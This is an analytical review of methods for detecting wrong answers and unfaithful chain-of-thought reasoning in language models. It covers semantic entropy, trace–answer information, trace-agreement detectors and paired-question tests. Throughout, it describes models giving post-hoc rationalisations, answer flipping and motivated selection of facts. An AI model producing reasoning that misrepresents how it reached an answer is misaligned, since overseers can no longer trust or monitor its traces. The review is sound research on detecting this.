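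The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, answered in a single sentence without a reasoning trace.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

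Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, although it is also used as a general hallucination detector. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed for sampling tokens. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, in response to the same prompt.

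They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where training has led a model to mislead the user. The formula can't detect these errors because it measures only how much the answers vary. If all ten samples give 398, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave 408. It is also zero if the model copies its answer from a hint every time.

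The AUROC of 0.790 counts every wrong answer as a positive case, including the repeated errors that the method cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer from the method's success that confabulations are a main category of error. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but the proportion of errors that are confabulations could be quite different in newer models, which may have fewer gaps in their knowledge.

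### A 2026 test on consecutive false claims

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested semantic entropy on errors that persist within a response. The theory is that once a model invents a fact, it treats it as settled and confidently builds on it. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the unsupported claims that started a run of errors with those that directly followed another unsupported claim.

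To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 fresh answers to the original prompt and used DeBERTa-large to classify each one as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral towards it. The score is the entropy over these three categories, so its maximum is log 3, or 1.10.

| Model | Mean entropy, first unsupported claim | Mean entropy, claim directly after another |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
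| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Entropy was 28–34% lower for the follow-on claims, which were also more common (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy cannot detect this kind of error.

However, entropy can be low here even when the model rarely repeats the claim. Suppose 23 of the 25 fresh answers entail a claim and two are neutral. The entropy is 0.28. It is also 0.28 if two entail the claim and 23 are neutral because they never mention the subject. The second case seems quite likely for follow-on claims. If a model invents an award and then the year someone won it, a fresh answer that doesn't contain the award won't mention the year either. The biography method avoids this problem by asking a question about each claim, so that every sample has to address it.

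The test also compares two groups of unsupported claims, so it does not show how well the score separates unsupported claims from supported ones. The models ran with their thinking mode off, so they produced no reasoning traces. The experiment is decent evidence that this version of semantic entropy is a weaker warning sign later in a run of errors, but it provides little evidence about errors that recur across samples.

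Chakrabarti's broader argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Semantic entropy uses only the model's own outputs, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Detecting such an error requires comparing the outputs with something outside the model, such as a stronger model's answers or a reference text.

### Why small samples mislead

Even when errors vary across samples, a few samples give a poor estimate of entropy. With two samples, the estimate is 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they differ. For the model that answers 408, 398 or 418 with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, two samples agree 44.5% of the time. The average estimate is therefore 0.38, while the true entropy is 0.94.

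Unanimous answers can mislead too. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time still gives its usual answer in all ten of ten runs 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the other answer at least once.

Ciosek and colleagues reduce this problem with a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a prior belief about how likely each meaning is and updates it as samples arrive. Suppose there are K possible meanings, and meaning j has appeared n_j times in N samples. The basic estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief:

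E[H] = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ_j ((α + n_j) / (Kα + N)) ψ(α + n_j + 1)

Here α sets the strength of the prior and ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number m above 1, ψ(m) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), minus about 0.577. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two matching samples give an estimate of 0.46, and ten give 0.25. Plain counting gives zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of certainty than two.

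The full estimator also uses 200 training questions to estimate the number of meanings, and it uses the probability of each sampled answer as a minimum for the probability of its meaning. If the first sample has probability 0.95, the entropy is probably low, and the user may not need a second sample.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with Llama-3.2-3B on trivia questions.

| Samples | Counting only | Bayesian estimator |
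|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.699 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| 6 | 0.783 | 0.795 |

Across their datasets, Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the earlier method with 59% as many samples. Their method can also vary the number of samples per question, stopping when the estimate is precise enough. The advantage over counting is largest with one or two samples and is mostly gone by six.

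This saving probably doesn't carry over to models that write reasoning traces. The estimator needs the probability of the answer given only the question, and Ciosek and colleagues say these probabilities are key to its good results. A user who entered a probability of 0.99 measured after a trace would get an entropy near zero from a single run, even if the next run gave a different answer.

### Sample sizes for reasoning models

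Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities, with up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They generated ten samples per question, repeatedly drew two, five or eight of them, and measured how well agreement among them separated correct answers from wrong ones.

They also asked the models to give a numerical confidence with each answer. Their combined score averages the agreement with the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

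| Tasks | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 | Agreement, 8 | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Agreement was still improving at eight samples, although the gains were getting smaller. In every subject, agreement between two samples combined with stated confidence did better than agreement alone across eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so most pairs of questions tie, and the stated confidence breaks the ties.

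Del and colleagues say that agreement does not overtake stated confidence within the range they tested, which is true on average but not for every task. On 1,101 law questions, agreement was ahead at two samples (0.614 against 0.585) and further ahead at eight (0.668 against 0.594). Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. For mathematics, its average AUROC ranged from 0.694 to 0.732 across prompts.

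About five to ten runs therefore seem enough to rank questions by how likely their answers are to be wrong, and asking the model for its confidence may reduce that number further. Finding a rare alternative answer to a given question takes many more runs.

Longer reasoning uses more tokens per run, so a fixed token budget allows fewer of those runs. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens, and agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort. Welch and colleagues found that agreement usually became a better guide when vision-language models wrote traces, but they used ten samples in both conditions, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

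## What variation in the answer implies about the role of the reasoning

Answers that vary between samples are more likely to be wrong, and it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning behind them is also more likely to be unfaithful. Researchers tend to leave the argument for this implicit, but a reconstruction might look like this:

1. If the trace did not produce the answer, the answer is not tied to the trace.
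2. An answer that is not tied to the trace varies between samples.
3. Therefore, variation in the answer flags unfaithful traces.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. Together they imply that every unfaithful trace comes with a varying answer, but faithful traces may come with varying answers too. A detector that flags varying answers would therefore catch every unfaithful trace but could also flag any number of faithful ones.

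### Where the premises fail

Premise 1 is close to true by definition if "tied" means that the trace causes the answer, but it is false if "tied" means only that the two are correlated across samples.

Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime. (It isn't; 17 × 23 = 391.) Half of its traces open with "391 looks prime" and half with "391 looks composite", and the rest of each trace supports the opening verdict. That argument doesn't produce the answer, but a reader can predict the answer perfectly from it.

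Premise 2 fails in both senses, because something other than the trace can determine the answer. A model might remember from training that 391 is not prime, or copy the answer from a hint. Cox and colleagues could usually predict a model's final answer from its activations before the trace began, so the answer could realistically be determined without the trace. The premise holds only when nothing else determines the answer either, and the model is effectively picking at random.

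A varying answer does not imply an unfaithful trace either. The model that is unreliable on 17 × 4 gives three different answers to 17 × 24, and each one follows from the multiplication in its trace.

### Splitting answer entropy into two parts

A standard identity from information theory clarifies what variation in the answer can show. Let q be the question, C the trace and A the answer (x, c and y in the earlier notation). This section uses base-2 logarithms, so entropy is in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

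The conditional mutual information I(A;C|q) measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer to a given question:

I(A;C|q) = Σ_{c,a} P(c,a|q) log [P(a|q,c) / P(a|q)]

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives two sums:

I(A;C|q) = −Σ_a P(a|q) log P(a|q) + Σ_c P(c|q) Σ_a P(a|q,c) log P(a|q,c)

The first sum is H(A|q), the ordinary answer entropy. The second is −H(A|q,C), where H(A|q,C) is the entropy that remains once the trace is known, averaged over traces. Rearranging gives the identity:

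H(A|q) = I(A;C|q) + H(A|q,C)

Answer entropy is the information the answer shares with the trace plus the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is known. *RAGEN-2* (2026) applies the same identity to prompts and traces, to separate how much traces differ between prompts from how much they vary within one prompt.

Suppose half of a model's traces leave a 90% chance of "yes" and the other half leave a 10% chance. The answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", so the answer entropy is 1 bit. After any one trace, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between trace and answer is 0.53 bits.

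### Estimating each part

A user can estimate H(A|q) by sampling many full runs and calculating the entropy of their final answers. To estimate H(A|q,C), the user holds one trace fixed, resamples only the answer several times, and calculates the entropy of those answers, then repeats this for several traces and averages the results. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of I(A;C|q).

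Estimating how much the answer varies once the reasoning is fixed requires sampling several answers from each trace. If every trace is different and comes with only one answer, the estimate is zero even when the model chose the answer by something like a coin toss.

Token probabilities can replace the resampling when the answer is short, since a user can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the trace. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) feeds in a longer answer token by token and reads the probabilities at each position. However, the paper measures how much the trace helps with the correct answer, while the identity concerns whatever answer the model gives.

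Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, directly estimate the information shared by the trace and the output. For each run, they take the log-probability of the output after its own trace and subtract the logarithm of that output's average probability over 16 traces for the same prompt. Suppose eight traces conclude "yes" and eight conclude "no", and an answer has probability 0.99 after a trace that agrees with it and 0.01 after one that doesn't. The average is 0.50, and the estimate is log₂(0.99/0.50), or 0.99 bits. Because the run's own trace is one of the 16, the estimate can never exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits, which is more than enough for a yes-or-no question.

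Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that uses less compute in *TrAC*. They took completed traces for mathematics problems, added the words "The final answer is", and had the model answer again at temperature zero. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. Such agreement is a strong signal of correctness, but they did not label any traces for faithfulness.

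The low figure for incorrect traces seems to conflict with *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which sampled eight answers at several points along each trace and found low entropy near the end whether the final answer was right or wrong. Both results can be true. Some of the incorrect traces may have stopped before reaching a conclusion. New answers can also agree with each other and still differ from the original, because the added cue changes the text the model is continuing. An estimate of H(A|q,C) that relies on a cue is therefore conditioned on slightly different text.

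A bigger problem is that most traces state their answer before they end, which also inflated answer probabilities. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) fed traces back to models and found that restated answers accounted for a quarter to a half of the resulting accuracy. When the model can copy its answer from the trace, the identity assigns nearly all of the variation to the shared part, regardless of what produced the stated answer.

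All of these estimates also require an interface that shows the full trace and lets the user continue from it, which the leading commercial models do not offer.

### Five ways to decide whether 391 is prime

The five cases below are invented, and the comparison between them is original analysis, not a published result. In the split cases, the model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half.

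| Case | What happens | Answer entropy (bits) | Shared with the trace | Left after the trace | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Every trace finds that 17 × 23 = 391, and the model answers "no" because of it. | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Rationalised | Every trace contains the same factorisation, but the model answers "no" from memory. | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Calculated split | Half the traces find that 17 × 23 = 391. The other half make an arithmetic slip and find no factor. The model answers accordingly. | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
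| Ignored trace | The traces list some divisions. The model then picks "yes" or "no" at random, whatever they show. | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Opening pick | The first sentence calls 391 prime or composite with equal probability. The rest argues for that verdict, and the answer matches it. | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Neither part of the identity can be negative, so both are zero when the answer never varies. This holds whether the model derived the answer from its reasoning or rationalised it afterwards, so taking more samples would not distinguish the two cases.

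*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), a paper on shortening reasoning traces, proves that the information a step shares with the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the step's own entropy. In the derived case, the line "17 × 23 = 391" appears in every trace, so its entropy is zero and its score is also zero, even though that line produced the answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment close to this pair. The same model either solved a maths problem or received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer, so both kinds of trace ended with the same answer. Probing still found a statistically significant difference between them in all seven open models, although it was weakest in the models distilled from reasoning models. A user who looks only at the final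 answers cannot see this difference.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small synthetic tasks, also notes that a chain with correct steps and a correct solution may be either step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. Comparing responses to related prompts might help tell the two apart. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures, such as deferring to a user's opinion, are hard to detect in single responses and show up only across related inputs.

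The calculated split and the opening pick also have identical values. In both, the trace completely determines the answer, so all of the variation in the answer is shared with the trace. They differ in which part of the trace determines it. The opening-pick trace begins with a verdict, and cutting the trace after that sentence could show whether the answer was already settled.

A detector that used total answer entropy would flag all three split cases, including the faithful one, and miss the rationalised case. One that used only the leftover entropy would flag only the ignored trace. That flag would be correct unless the model openly states in the trace that it is guessing. Such cases may be uncommon, though, since a model that has just written "so 391 is not prime" will rarely answer that it is prime.

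### How samples come to differ

A standard autoregressive model can't make a hidden choice of side before it writes anything, choose differently in different runs, and then argue for its choice, even though this explanation might seem less contrived than the opening pick.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes token generation as a causal model. In this model, the same text always gives the same distribution over the next token, the sampler draws from that distribution using noise that is independent at each step, and only the text carries over to the next step.

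Before the first token, the computation is the same in every run. The model may already lean toward an answer, but it leans the same way each time. If two runs end in different answers, they must have diverged at a sampled token, either in the trace or in the answer. So if the reasoning is post-hoc and the answers differ between runs, the model must have committed to its answer somewhere in the text.

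An experiment by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, is consistent with this. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked about each number in separate trials. If a model had settled on a number, its rates of answering "yes" across the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added up to less than 0.05. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1 with ten numbers, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. A total near zero could also mean that a model had a number and wrongly denied it, so the structure of the model is stronger evidence than these totals.

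Runs can diverge at a token that is easy to overlook. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a model asked to name the British head of state, whose answer may depend on whether its trace gives the current year as 2021 or 2024. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model working on a maths problem about a birthday party wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and went on to leave the host out of the count. When the researchers reduced its bias towards common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead, included the host and got the right answer. They present this as an illustration rather than a causal test. In both examples, the answer follows from what the model wrote after the fork, so a fork alone is not a sign of rationalisation.

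Papamichalis and Ruane prove an upper limit on answer entropy based on the uncertainty in the sampled tokens. The limit includes a term for connecting words, such as "Wait", that influence later content. In one distilled reasoning model, they measured 1.17 bits of shared information between a connecting word and the next content token, so a commitment to an answer could begin with a word that most readers would skip.

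Runs on commercial services can also differ for other reasons, such as small numerical variations between machines or changes in a search tool's results. If the service hides the reasoning, the model may commit to an answer in text that the user never sees.

### Association and causation

Mutual information measures association, not causation. It is also symmetric, so its value is the same whether the trace led to the answer or the reverse.

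Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied traces that a model wrote after seeing the answer. One of their scores is the share of the model's uncertainty about the answer that the trace removes. They set the high end of the scale by using the answer itself as the "trace", and the low end by using a trace written without seeing the answer. They also built a high-scoring control by adding an unordered list of terms from the answer to an ordinary trace. A trace can therefore predict the answer very well because it contains the answer, even if it has no reasoning that leads there.

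The causal structure is more helpful when the model writes the trace before the answer. For a fixed question, no hidden choice that varies between runs affects both the trace and the answer, so if I(A;C|q) is above zero, something in the text of the trace must have affected the answer. That could be the multiplication, as in the calculated split, or just the opening sentence. A value of zero doesn't rule out an effect. In the derived case, a different factorisation might well have changed the answer, but the model never wrote one.

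This also limits when a warning from Anwar and colleagues applies. They note that the shared information can be positive when the trace is a post-hoc explanation or contains parts of the output. For any one question, this can happen only if the answer differs between samples, because a post-hoc explanation shares no information with an answer that never changes.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, say a faithful trace needs three properties. It is sufficient if the answer has low entropy given the trace, complete if the prompt then adds almost nothing about the answer, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Their measure of sufficiency leaves out the prompt, so a prompt that shapes both the trace and the answer can make the two look connected. They say necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone", and testing it requires changing the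 trace.

One reported result does favour entropy. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, and the answer's entropy given the trace was lower for Qwen3-8B. But this compares the averages of two models, so it provides little evidence that entropy can identify the unfaithful traces of a single model.

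The original argument could still be true in a weaker form, in which unfaithful traces are more common when the answer is uncertain. The best evidence for this is in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026), which splits the answer's dependence on the trace into the part from steps that logically support the answer and the part from other steps, and counts the second part as unfaithful. Across the models and datasets tested, the unfaithful share had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 with the entropy of the answer's tokens, but no consistent relationship with correctness.

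Some of this correlation is probably built into the measure. When the supporting steps already make the answer almost certain, the unfaithful part and the entropy are both close to zero. Both parts also include only information from the trace, so an answer that the model takes entirely from memory adds nothing to either.

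## Disagreement between reasoning traces that reach the same answer

Even when every sample gives the same answer, the traces may differ, which can look like a sign of rationalisation. If the stated reasoning produced the answer, different reasoning should sometimes lead to a different answer, so if the answer stays the same whatever the model writes first, something else probably determined it.

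However, many questions have several valid routes to the same answer. Mehta (2026) points out in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* that majority voting relies on the fact that correct traces can take different routes and still agree. Variety among traces would then be a reason to trust the answer but also to distrust the reasoning.

### Compatible routes and incompatible premises

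Suppose three traces all conclude that 391 is not prime. The first tests small primes in turn until it reaches 17 × 23 = 391. The second writes 391 as 20² − 3² and factorises it as (20 − 3)(20 + 3). The third splits it into 340 + 51, both divisible by 17. The traces share almost no text, but each argument is correct and sufficient on its own. The model didn't need one particular route, but in each run it may still have used the route it wrote.

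Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example where the traces cannot all be true. A small reasoning model was asked where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. It identified the company as Smith Barney in one trace, "Smith & Nance" in another, and a firm that is now part of Ogilvy in a third. It answered New York all three times, which was wrong.

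A prior favouring New York would explain this. But the model may also have guessed a company each time and then named the city where it thought that company was based, which could often be New York because many large firms are based there. A fourth trace guessed "Smithson's Insurance" and answered Washington, D.C., so the choice of company may well have mattered. Incompatible premises prove that some traces contain false claims, and they make rationalisation more likely but don't establish it.

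Similar traces do not guarantee faithfulness either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared traces in which the same model gave opposite answers to a question under two prompts. With the final attribution removed, these traces were still 96% as similar as traces that reached the same answer. In one pair, both traces contained the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. A measure of overall similarity can easily miss a difference in the one sentence that decides the answer.

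### Measuring agreement between traces

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) made an early attempt to relate variation in explanations to faithfulness, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They compared a model's original trace with five samples at temperature 1, or with its traces for ten paraphrases of the question. Another model judged which steps entailed each other, and the score for two traces was

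agreement = (steps in a with a match in b + steps in b with a match in a) / (all steps in a and b)

If two of the three steps in one trace match steps in the other, and both steps in the other trace match steps in the first, the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

Tanneru and colleagues measured faithfulness with early answering, a test from Lanham and colleagues that cuts the trace short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. If it rarely does, the answer probably depends on the rest of the trace. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, higher agreement went with greater faithfulness on four of five datasets. But the test gave one faithfulness score per dataset, so the comparison has only five points and cannot show which individual traces are unfaithful. Tanneru and colleagues also didn't restrict the comparison to traces that reached the same answer.

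Their results only partly support their claim that correct answers have more consistent traces. Across the five datasets and two ways of varying the traces, the difference in consistency was significant at the 5% level in four of ten tests for InstructGPT and in none for GPT-3.5. A later paper with the same main title, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), adds statistical guarantees for this kind of uncertainty estimate, but these don't show that an explanation produced the answer.

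*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) does restrict the comparison to traces that support the majority answer. It splits each trace into claims and pairs them up in order. The distance between two claims is

d = 1 − ½ [P(first entails second) + P(second entails first)]

An unmatched claim costs 1, and the total is divided by the number of claims in the longer trace.

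This measure can give a large distance between two valid solutions. Suppose one trace for 17 × 24 has "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "340 + 68 = 408", and another has "17 × 25 = 425" and "425 − 17 = 408". If the entailment model finds no entailment between these calculations, each of the two pairs adds 1 to the total, and so does the leftover claim. The distance is then 3/3, the maximum. Two traces that contradicted each other at every step would get the same score. The agreement score from Tanneru and colleagues has the same problem. A measure based on contradiction could avoid it, since none of these calculations contradicts another.

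### How RACE combines traces and answers

Wang, Su and colleagues built a detector called RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), which does look for contradictions. They start from an identity for the combined entropy of the trace C and answer A:

H(C,A|q) = H(C|q) + H(A|q) − I(A;C|q)

When all the answers agree, only the first term is left, which is the variation in the traces.

RACE takes one main output at temperature zero and five samples at temperature 1. A small language model then condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE calculates four scores:

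1. **Contradiction between traces.** A classifier estimates the probability that each step of the main trace contradicts each sampled trace. RACE averages over the samples and gives more weight to steps that seem more important to the answer. If two steps have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and average contradiction probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.76.
2. **Answer uncertainty.** This is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex, which also takes account of how similar the answers within each group are.
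3. **Fit between trace and answers.** RACE feeds the condensed main trace and each sampled answer to a language model and averages the token entropy over the answer. High entropy suggests that the trace does not lead clearly to the answers.
4. **Discarded material.** This is the share of named people, places and other entities in the original main trace that the condensed version leaves out. If it drops four out of ten, the score is 0.4.

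The total is the sum of the four, and a higher total suggests a wrong answer.

The third score looks closest to a test of faithfulness, but RACE calculates it with the condensing model, so it measures whether the trace makes the answers predictable to a model other than the one that wrote the trace. The condensing model is also given the answer, and its training examples include only summaries that lead to the answer, so it could turn a rambling, post-hoc trace into a tidy argument.

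The table averages the published AUROCs for detecting wrong answers over seven reasoning models. "Raw traces" means the contradiction score on uncondensed traces.

| Dataset | Raw traces | Answers only (SINdex) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| NQ-Open | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| SQuAD | 0.554 | 0.769 | 0.796 |

RACE did better than SINdex in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of about 0.036. Wang and colleagues also tested the scores separately on HotpotQA, using five of the models. Contradiction between condensed traces averaged 0.773, slightly ahead of answer uncertainty at 0.756, while contradiction between raw traces averaged only 0.619.

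Condensing clearly helps, but part of the gain may come from bringing the answer into the comparison. Two condensed traces that argue for different cities will contradict each other because their answers differ. The evaluation includes questions where the answers varied, so it does not show how much trace disagreement adds when all the answers agree. The labels also come from a language model that compared each answer with a reference, so they record factual errors, not unfaithful reasoning.

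### Testing whether detectors respond to the reasoning

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) designed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one and leaves the reasoning alone. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. In both tests, each response keeps its original label, so a trace that led to a wrong answer still counts as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should still flag that trace.

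The paper tests eight detectors on five models and four benchmarks, with ten traces per question. One of the eight is the paper's own method, TRACT, which uses simple features of the text, such as growing use of hedging words, irregular step lengths and how much vocabulary the sampled traces share. The table averages the AUROCs over the five models.

| Benchmark | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
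|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.522 | 0.581 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.430 | 0.521 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.581 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.738 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

Some of the individual results behind these averages differ widely. For Gemma-3-27B on the science questions, RACE had an AUROC of 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE. For Nemotron-30B on object tracking, it had 0.276 under FORCE and 0.762 under REMOVE. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the correct responses as more suspicious.

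RACE's output can reasonably change under FORCE, because RACE checks whether the trace fits the answer. If the calculation in a trace gives 398 and FORCE changes the answer to 408, the two no longer match. This mismatch appears only in responses that were originally wrong, so it should make those responses easier to find. But RACE fell below 0.5 in eight of the 20 combinations, which is a serious problem for the claim that it evaluates reasoning.

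Zollicoffer and colleagues are less fair to answer-only measures. They call semantic entropy's chance-level score under FORCE a failure mode, but the score had to be at chance because every answer was identical.

TRACT's stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because TRACT leaves out answer announcements by design. Neither test removes an answer already stated in the reasoning, such as the 408 in "340 + 68 = 408". One of TRACT's features compares the vocabulary of the traces' last steps, so it could still detect whether the answers agree. TRACT's other features mostly describe style, and Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests does not prove that a detector checks the logic.

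### Whether voting selects faithful traces

Mehta asked whether taking more samples makes reasoning more faithful. Voting across samples might filter out unfaithful traces if their answers vary, or favour them if the model keeps rationalising the same prior belief. Mehta tested four models on 100 grade-school maths problems, with one, five or 20 traces per problem.

To measure faithfulness, Mehta asked each model for the answer without any reasoning, and counted a trace as faithful only if its answer differed from this direct answer. This is a poor test of whether the trace produced its answer, because a model that can answer directly can still work through the problem when it writes a trace. If a model's direct answer to 17 × 24 is 408, a trace with correct multiplication counts as unfaithful, while one with an error that leads to 398 counts as faithful.

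Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.270 with one sample to 0.891 with five, then fell to 0.661 with 20, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%. Mehta suggests the model was overthinking and second-guessing correct first impressions.

That explanation doesn't fit the design, because the model writes each trace without seeing the others. A trace from a batch of five should be as likely to count as faithful as a single trace. Chance variation is unlikely to explain a jump this large, so something else probably changed, such as how often the software failed to extract an answer. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some responses were missing.

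For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 78% to 90% with five samples, while the faithfulness score fell only slightly, from 0.540 to 0.510. That is the expected result if voting improves the choice of answer without changing the individual traces. But the scores are averages over all the traces, so they cannot show whether voting favours faithful ones. Testing that would require a better measure of faithfulness and a comparison between the traces that agreed with the majority and those that did not.

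### Asking the question in reverse

All of these methods compare traces for the same question or for paraphrases of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) compared traces for opposite questions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, and separately whether *House of Leaves* is longer. The model answered "yes" to both. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages each time, but it put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages in seven of ten traces for the first question and at about 600 in all ten for the second.

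Someone who resampled only the second question would see nothing suspicious, because all ten traces would have the same page counts, a valid comparison and the same answer. The contradiction appears only when the two questions are viewed side by side, and the model's text is enough to find it.

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs about subjects such as films, books and places, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to favour "yes" or "no" by at least five points. The favoured answer also had to be the wrong one for the question it answered less accurately.

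The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. When the researchers took 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. The very low rates are hard to interpret because a manual check suggested that about 2% of all pairs were ambiguous, which is more than the flagged share for several models.

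A careful reader could catch some unfaithful pairs from a single trace, without the second question. In what the researchers call answer flipping, the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives the other. They report it in 68.8% of GPT-4o-mini's unfaithful pairs and 93.7% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, although they describe it as less common.

*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) compared a model's explanations for medical questions that differed only in their pronouns. Most explanations stayed similar, but in some pairs the model treated a different symptom as decisive, or added or dropped diagnostic steps while reaching the same outcome. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two samples with the same pronoun.

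One objection to the paired questions is that their wording might lead a model to recall a different page count for each, then reason faithfully from it. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the errors lean consistently towards "yes" or "no" for each type of question. In Llama 3.3 70B, activations from before the reasoning began predicted about 67% of the variation in this leaning, at the best of the many positions they tested. They also found pairs where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. For example, when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared latitudes and answered "no". When asked the reverse, it often said that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" again.

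Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of those pairs. Differences in recall cannot explain these. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed, and here differences in recall are harder to rule out. The researchers say that giving the right value for one question and the wrong value for the other suggests motivated selection. But their criteria select pairs where the model does well on one question and badly on the other, so this pattern would be common among the flagged pairs whatever caused it.

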